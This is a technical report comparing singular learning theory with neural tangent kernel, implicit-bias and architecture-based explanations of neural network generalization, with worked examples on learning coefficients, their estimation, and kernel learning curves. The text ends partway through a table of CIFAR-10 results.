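# Singular learning theory compared with kernel, implicit-bias and architecture-based explanations of generalization

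## The question the theories answer, and how to compare them

Generalization is a trained model's success on data not used in its training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, usually by some form of gradient descent, to lower the training loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions on a fixed set of examples. People who use the network care instead about its generalization error, which is its expected error on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

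Modern networks are often overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. Classical statistics suggests that such a model can fit chance features of its sample along with the pattern and then predict badly. Yet large networks regularly reach zero training error and still predict well, and researchers have not agreed on why. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers one explanation. Others come from neural tangent kernel theory, from the study of which solutions gradient descent selects, and from accounts that start with the fit between a network's architecture and its data. To a fair extent these explanations answer different questions, though people often treat them as rivals.

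### More weights than data points

A Boolean function of seven inputs labels each of the 128 seven-bit strings 0 or 1, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied these functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a small network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and a single output. They checked that the network can express almost all of the functions. It has 2,001 parameters (own calculation: 7 × 40 + 40 for the first layer, 40 × 40 + 40 for the second, 40 + 1 for the output).

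Suppose one of the rules is the truth, and the network trains on the correct labels of 64 strings. It then has about 31 parameters per example. The labels don't constrain the other 64 strings, so 2⁶⁴ rules, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, fit the training data perfectly. A rule picked at random from these gets each unseen string right with probability one half, so it makes 32 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Only 83,278,001 of the perfect fits, about one in 220 billion, make at most six mistakes on the unseen strings, an error below 10% (own calculation, summing the binomial coefficients "64 choose k" for k from 0 to 6).

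An architecture's approximation error, L0, is the loss that remains at the best parameters it allows. Here L0 is zero for nearly every target, so the generalization error comes from the choice among functions that fit the training data perfectly.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, ran this experiment with a deeper network, ten layers of width 40, and compared it with an artificial learner that draws uniformly from the perfect fits. The uniform learner did no better than chance. The network did much better when the target rule was simple, meaning that a compression algorithm can shorten its table of 128 labels. When they started the same network from much larger random weights, it still fitted all 64 training strings, but its predictions on the simple targets got significantly worse. On very complex targets, every learner did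 badly.

These learners differ in their inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. "Learner" here means the combination of architecture, starting weights and training procedure. No inductive bias is good in general. Mingard and colleagues point out that the uniform learner and both versions of the network perform equally badly when averaged over all possible target rules, so a learner that does better on some targets does worse on others.

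An inductive bias can rule out some solutions entirely or merely prefer some to others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates the difference with polynomials. One can forbid all terms above degree two, or allow terms of very high degree but penalize their coefficients more heavily as the degree rises. With the penalty, data on a straight line still produce a straight line, because the higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, rule out solutions entirely. A fully connected network becomes convolutional if one deletes most of its weights and forces many of the rest to be equal, so that the same small filter operates at every position in the image.

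### From weights to functions

Training changes a network's weights, but generalization depends only on the function those weights produce. The architecture determines the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues write this map as M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ, where Θ is the set of allowed weight settings and F is the set of functions the model can express.

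The map sends very many weight settings to the same function. In the 2,001-parameter network, swapping two neurons within a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. The two layers allow (40!)² such reorderings, roughly 7 × 10⁹⁵ (own calculation). There are also continuous redundancies, because the neurons are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

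Functions do not get equal shares of the weight space. Draw the weights at random from some starting distribution, and the parameter-function map turns that into a probability for each function,

P(f) = Pr[ M(θ) = f ].

This is a prior over functions in the Bayesian sense, meaning a distribution over them before any data are seen. Two learners can express exactly the same functions but have very different priors, as in the example of the network with small and large starting weights. The number of functions a network can express does not determine what it will learn, because standard image networks can reach perfect or near-perfect training accuracy even on randomly assigned labels, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

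### Two questions in one puzzle

The mathematician Daniel Murfet, replying to Joar Skalse's post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, separated two meanings of the question "Why do neural networks generalize?" The first is how an overparameterized model can generalize at all. The second is why these networks, among all the overparameterized models one could build, generalize on these data.

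Whether a model with excess parameters can predict well is a much easier question, because a single example with a clear mechanism is enough to answer it. The example need not involve a neural network. Wilson uses a polynomial of degree 150, with a heavier penalty on higher-degree terms. It predicts sensibly on structured data and can also fit pure noise perfectly. If we accept this example, excess parameters do not by themselves ruin prediction.

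It does nothing to explain the following pair of results, though. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One was a small version of Inception, a convolutional design, with 1,649,402 parameters. Another was a plain fully connected network with 1,735,178. Without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), both reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On the test images Inception scored 85.75% and the fully connected network 52.39%. The parameter counts are within about 5% of each other and the training accuracy is identical, yet one network makes more than three times as many mistakes. (Zhang and colleagues use "generalization error" for the gap between training and test error. With training error at zero the two usages give the same number.)

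An answer to the question about actual networks must therefore mention some difference between these two networks and something about photographs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that many recent explanations don't meet the second requirement. These explanations identify a preference for smooth, small-norm or compressible functions and call this preference simplicity, but they don't explain why such functions should be right for the data at hand. Sterkenburg et al. know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction in the way that classical theory connects the size of a whole class of functions to it.

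The question about actual networks also has a coarse and a fine version. The coarse version asks why networks in general find the tiny fraction of perfect fits that predict well. The fine version asks why one reasonable network predicts better than another. Mingard and colleagues address only the coarse version, though they note that practitioners usually care more about the fine one. A theory can do well on the coarse version without explaining the difference in performance between Inception and the fully connected network.

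### The four accounts

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares theories of deep learning by the object each controls, the assumptions it requires, and the phenomena it does not cover. This scheme suits the four accounts well.

Singular learning theory studies the set of weights whose loss is close to the best achievable, and how fast the volume of that set shrinks as the permitted excess loss goes to zero. The exponent of the shrinkage is the learning coefficient, λ. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they explain the data, as the number of examples grows and the model, the prior over weights and the true distribution stay fixed. It does not describe gradient descent. Its main results also require the loss to be an analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness, and the model to contain the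 true distribution, as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) states.

Neural tangent kernel theory studies how a training step on one input changes the prediction at another. The kernel measures this effect as the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at the two inputs. In a suitable limit of very wide layers, the kernel keeps its initial value throughout training, and gradient descent becomes kernel regression, a classical method that mathematicians can analyse in detail. But *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) explains that this limit describes a "lazy" regime, in which the network's internal features hardly change.

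Theories of implicit bias describe which of the many solutions with equal training loss gradient descent reaches for a given dataset, architecture and starting point. In linear models, for instance, it converges to a solution of small norm. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) starts from the observation that gradient-based training seems to prefer solutions that generalize. But a proof that the algorithm converges to a small-norm solution does not show that this solution predicts well on natural data.

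Architecture-based accounts compare the functions favoured by the parameter-function map with the structure of the data. They mostly treat the training algorithm as a fixed sampler. For example, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, samples nearly uniformly from the weights with zero training error. This approach leaves out differences between optimizers.

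These accounts do not divide neatly between the two questions. Singular learning theory mainly addresses whether good generalization is possible. According to one commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, it provides a framework in which Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize poorly. That is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows, and it does not yet explain why good generalization happens. Kernel theory can address particular data, but only for a network whose features do not change during training. Implicit bias offers a mechanism for choosing among perfect fits but leaves open whether the chosen fit generalizes well. Architecture-based accounts most directly address the question about these networks and these data, so they have the greatest need to specify what the data are like.

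### What a good answer has to do

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven requirements for a theory that predicts generalization error. The theory's predictions should change correctly with the data, the training set size, the architecture and the optimizer, and they should be close to the true error. The theory itself should be computable and rigorous. Four tests, which overlap with these requirements, show how the theories in this report differ.

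1. Does the theory predict a number before training? The strong version asks for an error rate from the architecture, the data and the number of examples, without a single gradient step. A quantity that one can measure only at the trained weights may still be informative, but it works as a diagnosis and not as a forecast. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, ask for quantitative claims that simple, repeatable experiments can check, and also for explicitness about where a theory stops applying.

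2. Does it rank architectures? Inception against the fully connected network is the minimal case. Valle-Pérez and Louis went a good deal further and compared their own bound on the error with measurements for 19 architectures on five image datasets. A theory also has to get the absence of an effect right, because once a network is large enough, adding parameters changes its performance rather little.

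3. Does it hold at realistic sample sizes? Some theories are exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity, and overparameterization means having few examples relative to weights. Whether that is fatal is a live dispute. Another contributor to the same comment thread guesses that networks already generalize at sample sizes well below those at which the leading terms of singular learning theory outweigh the terms it neglects. The reply is that expansions of this kind often work far from the limit, and that theory alone cannot tell when. Bounds on the error can fail in a cruder way: Valle-Pérez and Louis cite a result that some common ones rise as the training set grows, while the measured error falls.

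4. Does it cover what gradient descent does? Practical training runs on one fixed dataset and follows one path through the weights. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, are careful about this. They use learning coefficients to determine which of several low-loss regions a Bayesian learner would favour, and treat the moment at which training moves from one region to another as a separate matter of optimization.

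A theory can fail all four tests and still explain how generalization is possible. For explaining why actual networks generalize, the most important test is whether the theory ranks architectures correctly, and a theory can pass that test while failing the one on gradient descent. For example, Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound tracks differences between datasets, training-set sizes and architectures, but they say it cannot capture the effect of changing the optimizer.

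## What singular learning theory says about generalization

In a classical statistical model with d parameters, a Bayesian learner trained on n examples has an expected excess error of about d/(2n). Watanabe proved that for a much wider class of models this error is about λ/n, where the learning coefficient λ is at most d/2 and can be far smaller.

The 2,001-parameter network from the previous section shows how much this could matter. With λ = d/2 and 64 training examples, the formula gives an excess loss of about 16 nats per prediction (nats are units of information based on natural logarithms). Guessing with a fair coin gives a loss of 0.69 nats. λ would have to be below about 44 for the formula to give a lower figure than that (own calculation). A sample this small is well outside the formula's proper range, but the comparison indicates how large a reduction in λ the theory has to explain.

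### The model, the truth and the loss

The theory starts from a model p(y | x, w), which assigns a probability to each output y at input x when the weights are w; a true distribution q, which generates the data; and a prior φ(w) over the weights. The value of λ depends on all three, so the same architecture can have different values of λ on different datasets.

The loss L(w) is the average of −log p(y | x, w) over data from q. With Gaussian noise this is the mean squared error, up to constants. Subtracting the part that no model could remove leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

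K(w) = average over q of log[ q(y | x) / p(y | x, w) ].

K is zero exactly when the weights reproduce the true distribution. L0 is the smallest value of L and includes the irreducible noise unless stated otherwise.

A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change as the weights move, is invertible everywhere. Near its best parameter, a regular model's K looks like a quadratic bowl. Neural networks break both conditions, if only because of the ReLU rescalings in the previous section. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, Murfet treats these universal symmetries as dull and is more interested in how different solutions in the same network can be degenerate in different ways and to different degrees.

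### How fast the good region shrinks

Let V(t) be the prior volume of the weights whose K is within t of its minimum. As t goes to zero,

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1),

where λ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states this law for losses that are analytic in the weights and priors that are smooth and positive.

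Two small models illustrate this (own calculation, with noise variance ½ in both). In the first, the learner estimates two means, w₁ and w₂, from noisy readings of both. The true means are zero, so K = w₁² + w₂². The second is a linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, y = w₁w₂x + noise, where x is +1 or −1. The true output is pure noise, so K = w₁²w₂².

For the first loss, the set K < t is a disc of area πt, so λ = 1 and m = 1, the values for a regular model with two parameters. For the second, the set is a cross-shaped region around the two axes, where |w₁w₂| < √t. Its area inside the square from −1 to 1 is 4√t · (1 + ½ log(1/t)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. At t = 0.0001, the disc fills 0.008% of the square and the cross fills 5.6%.

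For harder losses, Watanabe's method uses Hironaka's resolution of singularities theorem to change coordinates so that K becomes a product of even powers. If the j-th coordinate appears in K to the power 2k_j, and the change of variables multiplies the volume element by that coordinate to the power h_j, then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/2k_j, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The loss w₁²w₂² already has this form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates, so λ = ½ and m = 2. For w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²) and a volume factor |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1 (own calculation). This is far too difficult to do by hand for a deep nonlinear network.

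### From volume to prediction error

A Bayesian learner averages predictions over all settings of the weights. Each setting counts in proportion to its prior density times the probability of the training data under that setting. The marginal likelihood is that probability averaged over the prior, and the free energy F_n is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood.

To see where λ enters, replace the loss on the sample by its expected value. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, note that this does not affect the leading terms. The marginal likelihood is then exp(−nL0) times the prior average of exp(−n(K − K_min)), where K_min is the lowest value K reaches. Weights whose K exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the average is roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm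 gives

F_n ≈ nL0 + λ log n − (m−1) log log n,

with an error that stays bounded as n grows.

The prediction law follows from an identity. The increase in free energy from n to n + 1 examples is minus the log of the probability that the learner had assigned to the new example. On average, therefore, the generalization error is the slope of the free energy:

generalization error ≈ L0 + λ/n − (m−1)/(n log n).

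Differentiating an approximation does not prove the result, but Watanabe's theorem guarantees the first two terms. The last term is smaller than λ/n by a factor of order log n, so it shrinks very slowly relative to λ/n as n grows.

At n = 1,000, the two toy models have the following excess errors in nats (own calculation; L0 is zero for both after subtracting the noise).

| Loss | d/2n | λ/n | with the m term | direct calculation |
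|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0.00100 | 0.00050 | 0.00036 | 0.00038 |

The values in the last column come from direct calculation rather than from the theory. For the first model with a flat prior, the exact value is log(1 + 1/n). The second model depends on its weights only through the product u = w₁w₂, and a uniform prior on the square gives u the density ½ log(1/|u|). For a given dataset, the posterior for u is proportional to this density times a Gaussian of variance 1/(2n) centred on the least-squares estimate, and the excess error is very nearly the square of the posterior mean. Averaging that squared mean over datasets by numerical integration gives 0.00038.

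The network with two weights behaves like a model with one parameter, which is why λ = ½. It does slightly better than that model because its prior is concentrated near u = 0, the true value. If the true product were 0.5, λ would still be ½, but m would be 1 and this advantage would disappear. The leading term λ/n is about a third too high in this example, even with 500 examples per weight.

A larger linear network shows how adding weights can lower the predicted error. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs has 200 weights and computes a product of two 10 × 10 matrices. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for λ in linear networks of any depth. For this network, it gives λ = 37.5 if the true map is zero, 42 if it has rank 2, 47 at rank 5 and 50 at full rank (own calculation). A single 10 × 10 matrix has half as many weights and can express exactly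 the same functions, but its λ is 50 for every true map. The predicted error under Bayesian learning is therefore lower for the larger model when the true map has low rank. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) evaluated the formula for many random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that λ fell with depth while the number of weights rose.

The free energy also determines which solutions the posterior favours. Each region of the weight space has its own lowest loss and its own λ, and the posterior favours the region where n × loss + λ log n is smallest. Suppose one region has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.01 nats per example. The posterior favours the first region, which is simpler but less accurate, below about 43,000 examples and moves to the second above that (own calculation). Murfet describes Bayesian learning in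 singular models as a series of such jumps. He adds that the formula is asymptotic, so unknown lower-order terms could in principle prevent a jump in a real system, and that nobody has rigorously justified applying this account to gradient descent.

The λ/n law rests on these premises:

- Prediction is Bayesian, so it averages over the posterior.
- n is large while the model, the prior and the truth stay fixed.
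- The log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, which range over a bounded region. A ReLU has a corner at zero, so ReLU networks do not meet the condition as stated.
- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, and so is the new example.
- The model contains the truth, or else satisfies a weaker condition known as relatively finite variance. Under that condition all the best weight settings give the same predictions, and the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between the best prediction and any other is at most a constant times its mean. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data satisfy this.

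### The cost of halving the loss

Lau and colleagues interpret λ as a quantity of information. Suppose we know the weights precisely enough to bring the excess loss below t. Bringing it below t/2 means narrowing the search from a region of volume V(t) to one of volume V(t/2), which takes log₂[V(t)/V(t/2)] bits. When m = 1 and t is small, this is about λ bits.

For w₁² + w₂², each halving of t requires exactly one more bit. For w₁²w₂², it requires 0.41 bits at t = 0.0001 and approaches half a bit as t shrinks (own calculation). Murfet gives a similar example in the interview. If the loss near a solution is a sum of ten squares, the local λ is 5, but it drops to 4 if the loss is a sum of only eight squares, with two directions left free.

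This reading also makes sense of the prediction law. The relevant tolerance at n examples is about 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. If a learner's excess error is λ/k after k examples, its excess errors over the n to 2n examples in which the tolerance halves add up to λ log 2 nats, or λ bits (own calculation).

The width of the basin around a solution at a given tolerance t depends on both the exponent λ and the constant c, so a low λ does not necessarily mean a wide basin. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = ½, but the first basin is ten times wider at every tolerance. A smaller λ can even go with a narrower basin. At t = 0.0001, the loss w², with λ = ½, allows an interval of length 0.02, while 10⁸w⁴, with λ = ¼, allows only 0.002. The more degenerate loss has the larger volume only when t is below 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to roughly a hundred million examples (own calculation). At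 realistic sample sizes, the constant can therefore matter more than the exponent, and the λ/n law does not include the constant.

Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, because such a change can stretch volumes only by bounded factors, which affect the constant but not λ. Curvature lacks this property, since a ReLU rescaling changes the curvature of the loss but not λ.

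### Measuring λ at a trained solution

λ as defined so far takes in the whole weight space, which nobody can search for a large network. Lau and colleagues define a local version. Take a minimum w* of the expected loss, draw a small ball around it in which no point has lower loss, and measure how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks within that ball. The exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(w*). The global λ is the smallest LLC among the best solutions.

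Their estimator needs only samples of the training loss near the solution:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · [ average of L_n(w) over sampled w − L_n(w*) ], with β = 1/log n.

L_n is the loss on the training set. The samples come from a softened posterior, proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) times a Gaussian that keeps w near w*. To see why the formula works, suppose V(t) = c·t^λ. The excess loss t of a sample then has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ (own calculation). For an ordinary sum of squares, each square contributes 1/2 to λ.

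The factor β spreads the samples more widely than the true posterior would. Watanabe showed that when β = 1/log n, the average of nL_n over the samples matches the two leading terms of the free energy. The remaining random error in λ̂ is of order √(λ/(2 log n)). With a million examples, this is about 6 (0.6%) for λ = 1,000 and about 0.13 (more than a quarter of the value) for λ = ½ (own calculation).

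To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent with deliberate noise. Starting from w*, each step is

Δw = (ε/2) · [ −nβ × gradient of the loss on a small batch + γ(w* − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance ε.

The gradient term moves the walk towards low loss, the γ term pulls it back towards w*, and the noise keeps it exploring. Each sample takes about as much compute as one ordinary training step. One records the loss during the walk, discards the early values, and averages the rest.

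The method needs careful tuning. If the step size ε is too small, the walk doesn't spread far enough and the estimate is too low; if it is too large, the estimate is too high or the walk diverges. The estimate can be negative if the walk finds weights with lower loss than w*. The method also replaces the ball with a Gaussian pull for convenience, but Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this preserves λ for a suitable γ.

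Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that estimates of λ can be noticeably off even with perfect sampling. For the second toy model, with loss u²v², Cai calculated that an ideal sampler would give 0.43 at nβ = 10,000, while λ is 0.5. The multiplicity m = 2 causes the shortfall, which shrinks only as 1/log(nβ). By Cai's formula, nβ would have to be around 10⁴¹ for the estimate to reach 0.49 (own calculation).

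The estimate also depends heavily on the reference loss L_n(w*), since any error in it is multiplied by nβ. When Cai used the lowest noisy loss seen along the walk as the reference, the estimate for the same toy loss was about 11. Cai also trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and compared three reasonable choices of reference. After 40 passes through the data, these gave average estimates of 253, 117 and 503. After a single pass, the standard choice gave −3,161, because the weights were far from a minimum. Estimates taken in the middle of training are therefore hard to interpret as learning coefficients in the strict sense.

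### Tests on deep linear networks

Testing the estimator requires networks whose λ is known, and Aoyagi's formula gives λ for deep linear networks. These networks have no nonlinearity between their layers, so a single matrix could compute the same function, but their losses are highly degenerate as functions of the separate layers.

Furman and Lau generated random linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to about 100 million, with up to 40 layers in the largest class. They ran between 54 and 100 experiments per class, 545 in all, on synthetic datasets of 100,000 or a million examples. Their estimates of the learning coefficient closely followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the weights that generated the data and at weights found by gradient descent, even though the second case uses the same data to find the weights and to compute the estimate.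 Some sampling walks diverged, and the sampler settings had to change with network size.

They also checked whether using small-batch gradients changes the estimate of λ. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower method that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. No exact value of λ is available for that network, so the comparison doesn't show whether either estimate is accurate.

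The linear tests were flawed, however, because Aoyagi's formula gives the global λ, the minimum over all the best solutions, whereas the estimator measures the LLC at one solution. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but could not be sure. The formula gave only a lower bound on the true LLC, so an estimator that somewhat underestimated the LLC at a less degenerate solution could have looked accurate.

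Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity. They used newer results on the geometry of linear networks to construct solutions whose LLC they could calculate exactly. Some were the most degenerate solutions, in networks of 100,000 to 100 million weights. They also constructed more typical solutions, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation for these takes too much computation in larger networks. They then compared five samplers, including plain SGLD.

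Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical solutions but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. Larger steps helped little there and made more of the walks fail. In the bigger networks, two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, gave better estimates over a wider range of settings. They were also better at ranking solutions by their true LLC, which is often what users care about. However, both overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, which remains unexplained. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version, partly because it fails obviously when the step size is too large. On the attention heads of a small transformer, plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number with no warning.

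Researchers do not yet know why any of these samplers works. The standard convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from the origin. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails when N is two or more.

The estimator's success on linear networks may not carry over to nonlinear ones. In a linear network, λ at a solution is always half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises, as in Murfet's sums of squares. If the solution is a crossing point, the directions are counted at typical solutions nearby. In general, half the number of directions is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the one-parameter loss w⁴ rises in one direction, but its λ is ¼ rather than ½. Hitchcock and Hoogland leave benchmarks with other kinds of degeneracy to future work. Furman and Lau say that the estimator's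 accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain unknown until mathematicians can derive exact values of λ for some of them. For image networks such as ResNet-18, Lau and colleagues therefore rely on comparisons between similar models rather than on the absolute size of the estimate.

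## What neural tangent kernel theory predicts

Training a very wide network amounts to kernel regression, so neural tangent kernel theory can predict the generalization error before training begins, using the architecture, the data and the number of examples. But the prediction assumes that the kernel stays fixed, and in ordinary networks it changes within a few passes through the data.

### How learning one example changes other predictions

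Let f(x) be the network's output at input x, and let the training loss be half the sum of the squared errors f(x_i) − y_i. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights move along the negative gradient of this loss. The chain rule then gives the change in the output at any input x, whether or not x is in the training set:

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i k(x, x_i) · (f(x_i) − y_i), where k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

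The gradients are with respect to the weights, and k is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. An error at x_i changes the prediction at x in proportion to k(x, x_i). If the gradients at two photographs are nearly parallel, learning the label of one moves the prediction for the other in the same direction, and if they are orthogonal, it leaves the other prediction unchanged.

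The equation holds for a differentiable network of any width. It is hard to solve because k depends on the weights, which change during training.

### Why the kernel stays fixed in a very wide network

Jacot and colleagues proved two results about fully connected networks with a smooth nonlinearity, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. At random starting weights, the kernel converges to a function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. The kernel then stays equal to that function during training, for any finite training time.

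A network with N hidden neurons, no nonlinearity, one input and one output shows why (own calculation). Its output is f(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_j w_j x. At x = x′ = 1 the kernel is the average of a_j² + w_j² over the neurons, which is close to 2 when the starting weights are standard Gaussians and N is large. Suppose f starts at 0, k starts at 2, and the network trains on the single example x = 1, y = 1. Gradient flow gives df/dt = −k(f − 1) and dk/dt = −4f(f − 1)/N. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives

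k² = 4 + 4f²/N.

When f reaches 1, the kernel has grown by 41% if N = 1, by 0.5% if N = 100 and by 0.005% if N = 10,000. Each weight moves by only about 0.5/√N, but together these changes raise the output by 1. Similarly, Jacot and colleagues point out that individual hidden neurons in deep networks hardly change, but their collective change still lets the lower layers learn.

Width alone does not guarantee a fixed kernel. If the target in this example is √N instead of 1, the kernel grows by 41% at every width (own calculation). So whether training is lazy or rich (meaning that features change) depends on the scale of the outputs and weights as well as the number of neurons.

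With a fixed kernel, the equation for the training outputs is linear. Let H be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The errors along each eigenvector of H decay exponentially, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. If the outputs start at zero and H is invertible, training ends at

f(x) = [k(x, x₁), …, k(x, x_n)] H⁻¹ y,

which is kernel regression with no penalty term. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved a version for ReLU networks of large but finite width. At any given test input, the trained network's prediction is within a chosen tolerance of the kernel's, with high probability. The width this requires is polynomial in the number of examples and several other quantities.

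### How much of a target n examples reveal

To calculate the generalization error, we write the target as a sum Σ v_i φ_i of the kernel's eigenfunctions, where v_i² is the target's power in component i. The kernel only rescales an eigenfunction φ, so the average of k(x, x′)φ(x′) over inputs x′ equals μφ(x), where μ is the eigenvalue. The eigenfunctions depend on the architecture and the distribution of inputs but not on the labels.

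In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) used methods from statistical physics to derive a formula for the average error in each component. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) derived it more simply and gave it a simpler form. Without noise or a penalty term, the formula has three steps.

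1. Find the number κ for which Σ μ_i/(μ_i + κ) = n.
2. Compute the learnability of each component, L_i = μ_i/(μ_i + κ). On average, the regression recovers this fraction of the component's coefficient.
3. The expected squared error is [n/(n − Σ L_i²)] · Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i².

The number κ is a soft threshold that falls as n grows. Regression recovers components with eigenvalues well above κ and misses those with eigenvalues well below it. This preference for large eigenvalues, called spectral bias, also appears during training, when errors on large-eigenvalue components decay fastest.

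The factor in front of the sum measures how much overfitting increases the error, and it is always greater than one. Label noise of variance σ² adds σ² to the sum, so it has the same effect as target power in components that the kernel cannot learn at all.

In this example, a kernel has 10 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001. The target is noiseless, with half its power in one eigenfunction from the first group and half in one from the second. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The formula gives the following (own calculation).

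| Examples | Learnability, large eigenvalue | Learnability, small eigenvalue | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.0007 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.011 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 900 | 0.9999 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Twenty examples are enough to learn most of the first component, while the second needs hundreds. With five examples the error is slightly higher than with none, because the regression incorrectly fits part of the small-eigenvalue component with functions that are easier to learn.

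Simon and colleagues proved that the learnabilities in any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly n, whatever the kernel. A kernel that learns some functions from fewer examples must therefore learn others less well. The derivation of the error formula is not rigorous, because it replaces the kernel's features with Gaussian ones. In experiments, the formula matched both kernel regression and trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons, and agreement remained good down to a width of 20.

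For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the target function's components group by polynomial degree. Bordelon and colleagues showed that with about d^ℓ examples in d dimensions, kernel regression has learned the degrees below ℓ, is partway through learning degree ℓ, and has learned almost nothing above it. When they checked this on trained networks, a four-layer network with 500 neurons per hidden layer needed more than about 200 examples to learn degree-2 targets and did not learn degree-4 targets at any sample size they tested.

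One can compute the eigenfunctions numerically for real images. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) compared two MNIST tasks, separating the digits 0 and 1 and separating 8 and 9. The NTK's eigenvalues were very similar for both tasks, so the eigenvalues alone would not have shown which task was easier. But the 0-or-1 labels had more of their power in the top eigenfunctions, and error on that task fell faster as examples were added. The predicted error curves closely matched the measured ones.

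### Ranking architectures before training

Each architecture has its own kernel, so changing the architecture changes the predicted error on the same data. In the example above, the expected error with 20 training examples is 0.012 if the whole target lies on one large-eigenvalue component, and 1.70 if it lies on a small-eigenvalue component (own calculation). Two architectures with identical eigenvalues could therefore differ in error by a factor of about 140 on one target, if their kernels assign those eigenvalues to different functions.

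Canatar and colleagues conclude that the theory can predict which architectures suit a task, based on how much of the target's power lies in the kernel's top eigenfunctions. One can also run kernel regression on the data directly, without the formula or any gradient steps.

Arora and colleagues did this for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using the first efficient algorithm for computing the networks' kernels exactly. They compared five depths, with and without global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image before the final layer. The finite networks had 1,024 channels per layer and trained without data augmentation, batch normalization or weight decay. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

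| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
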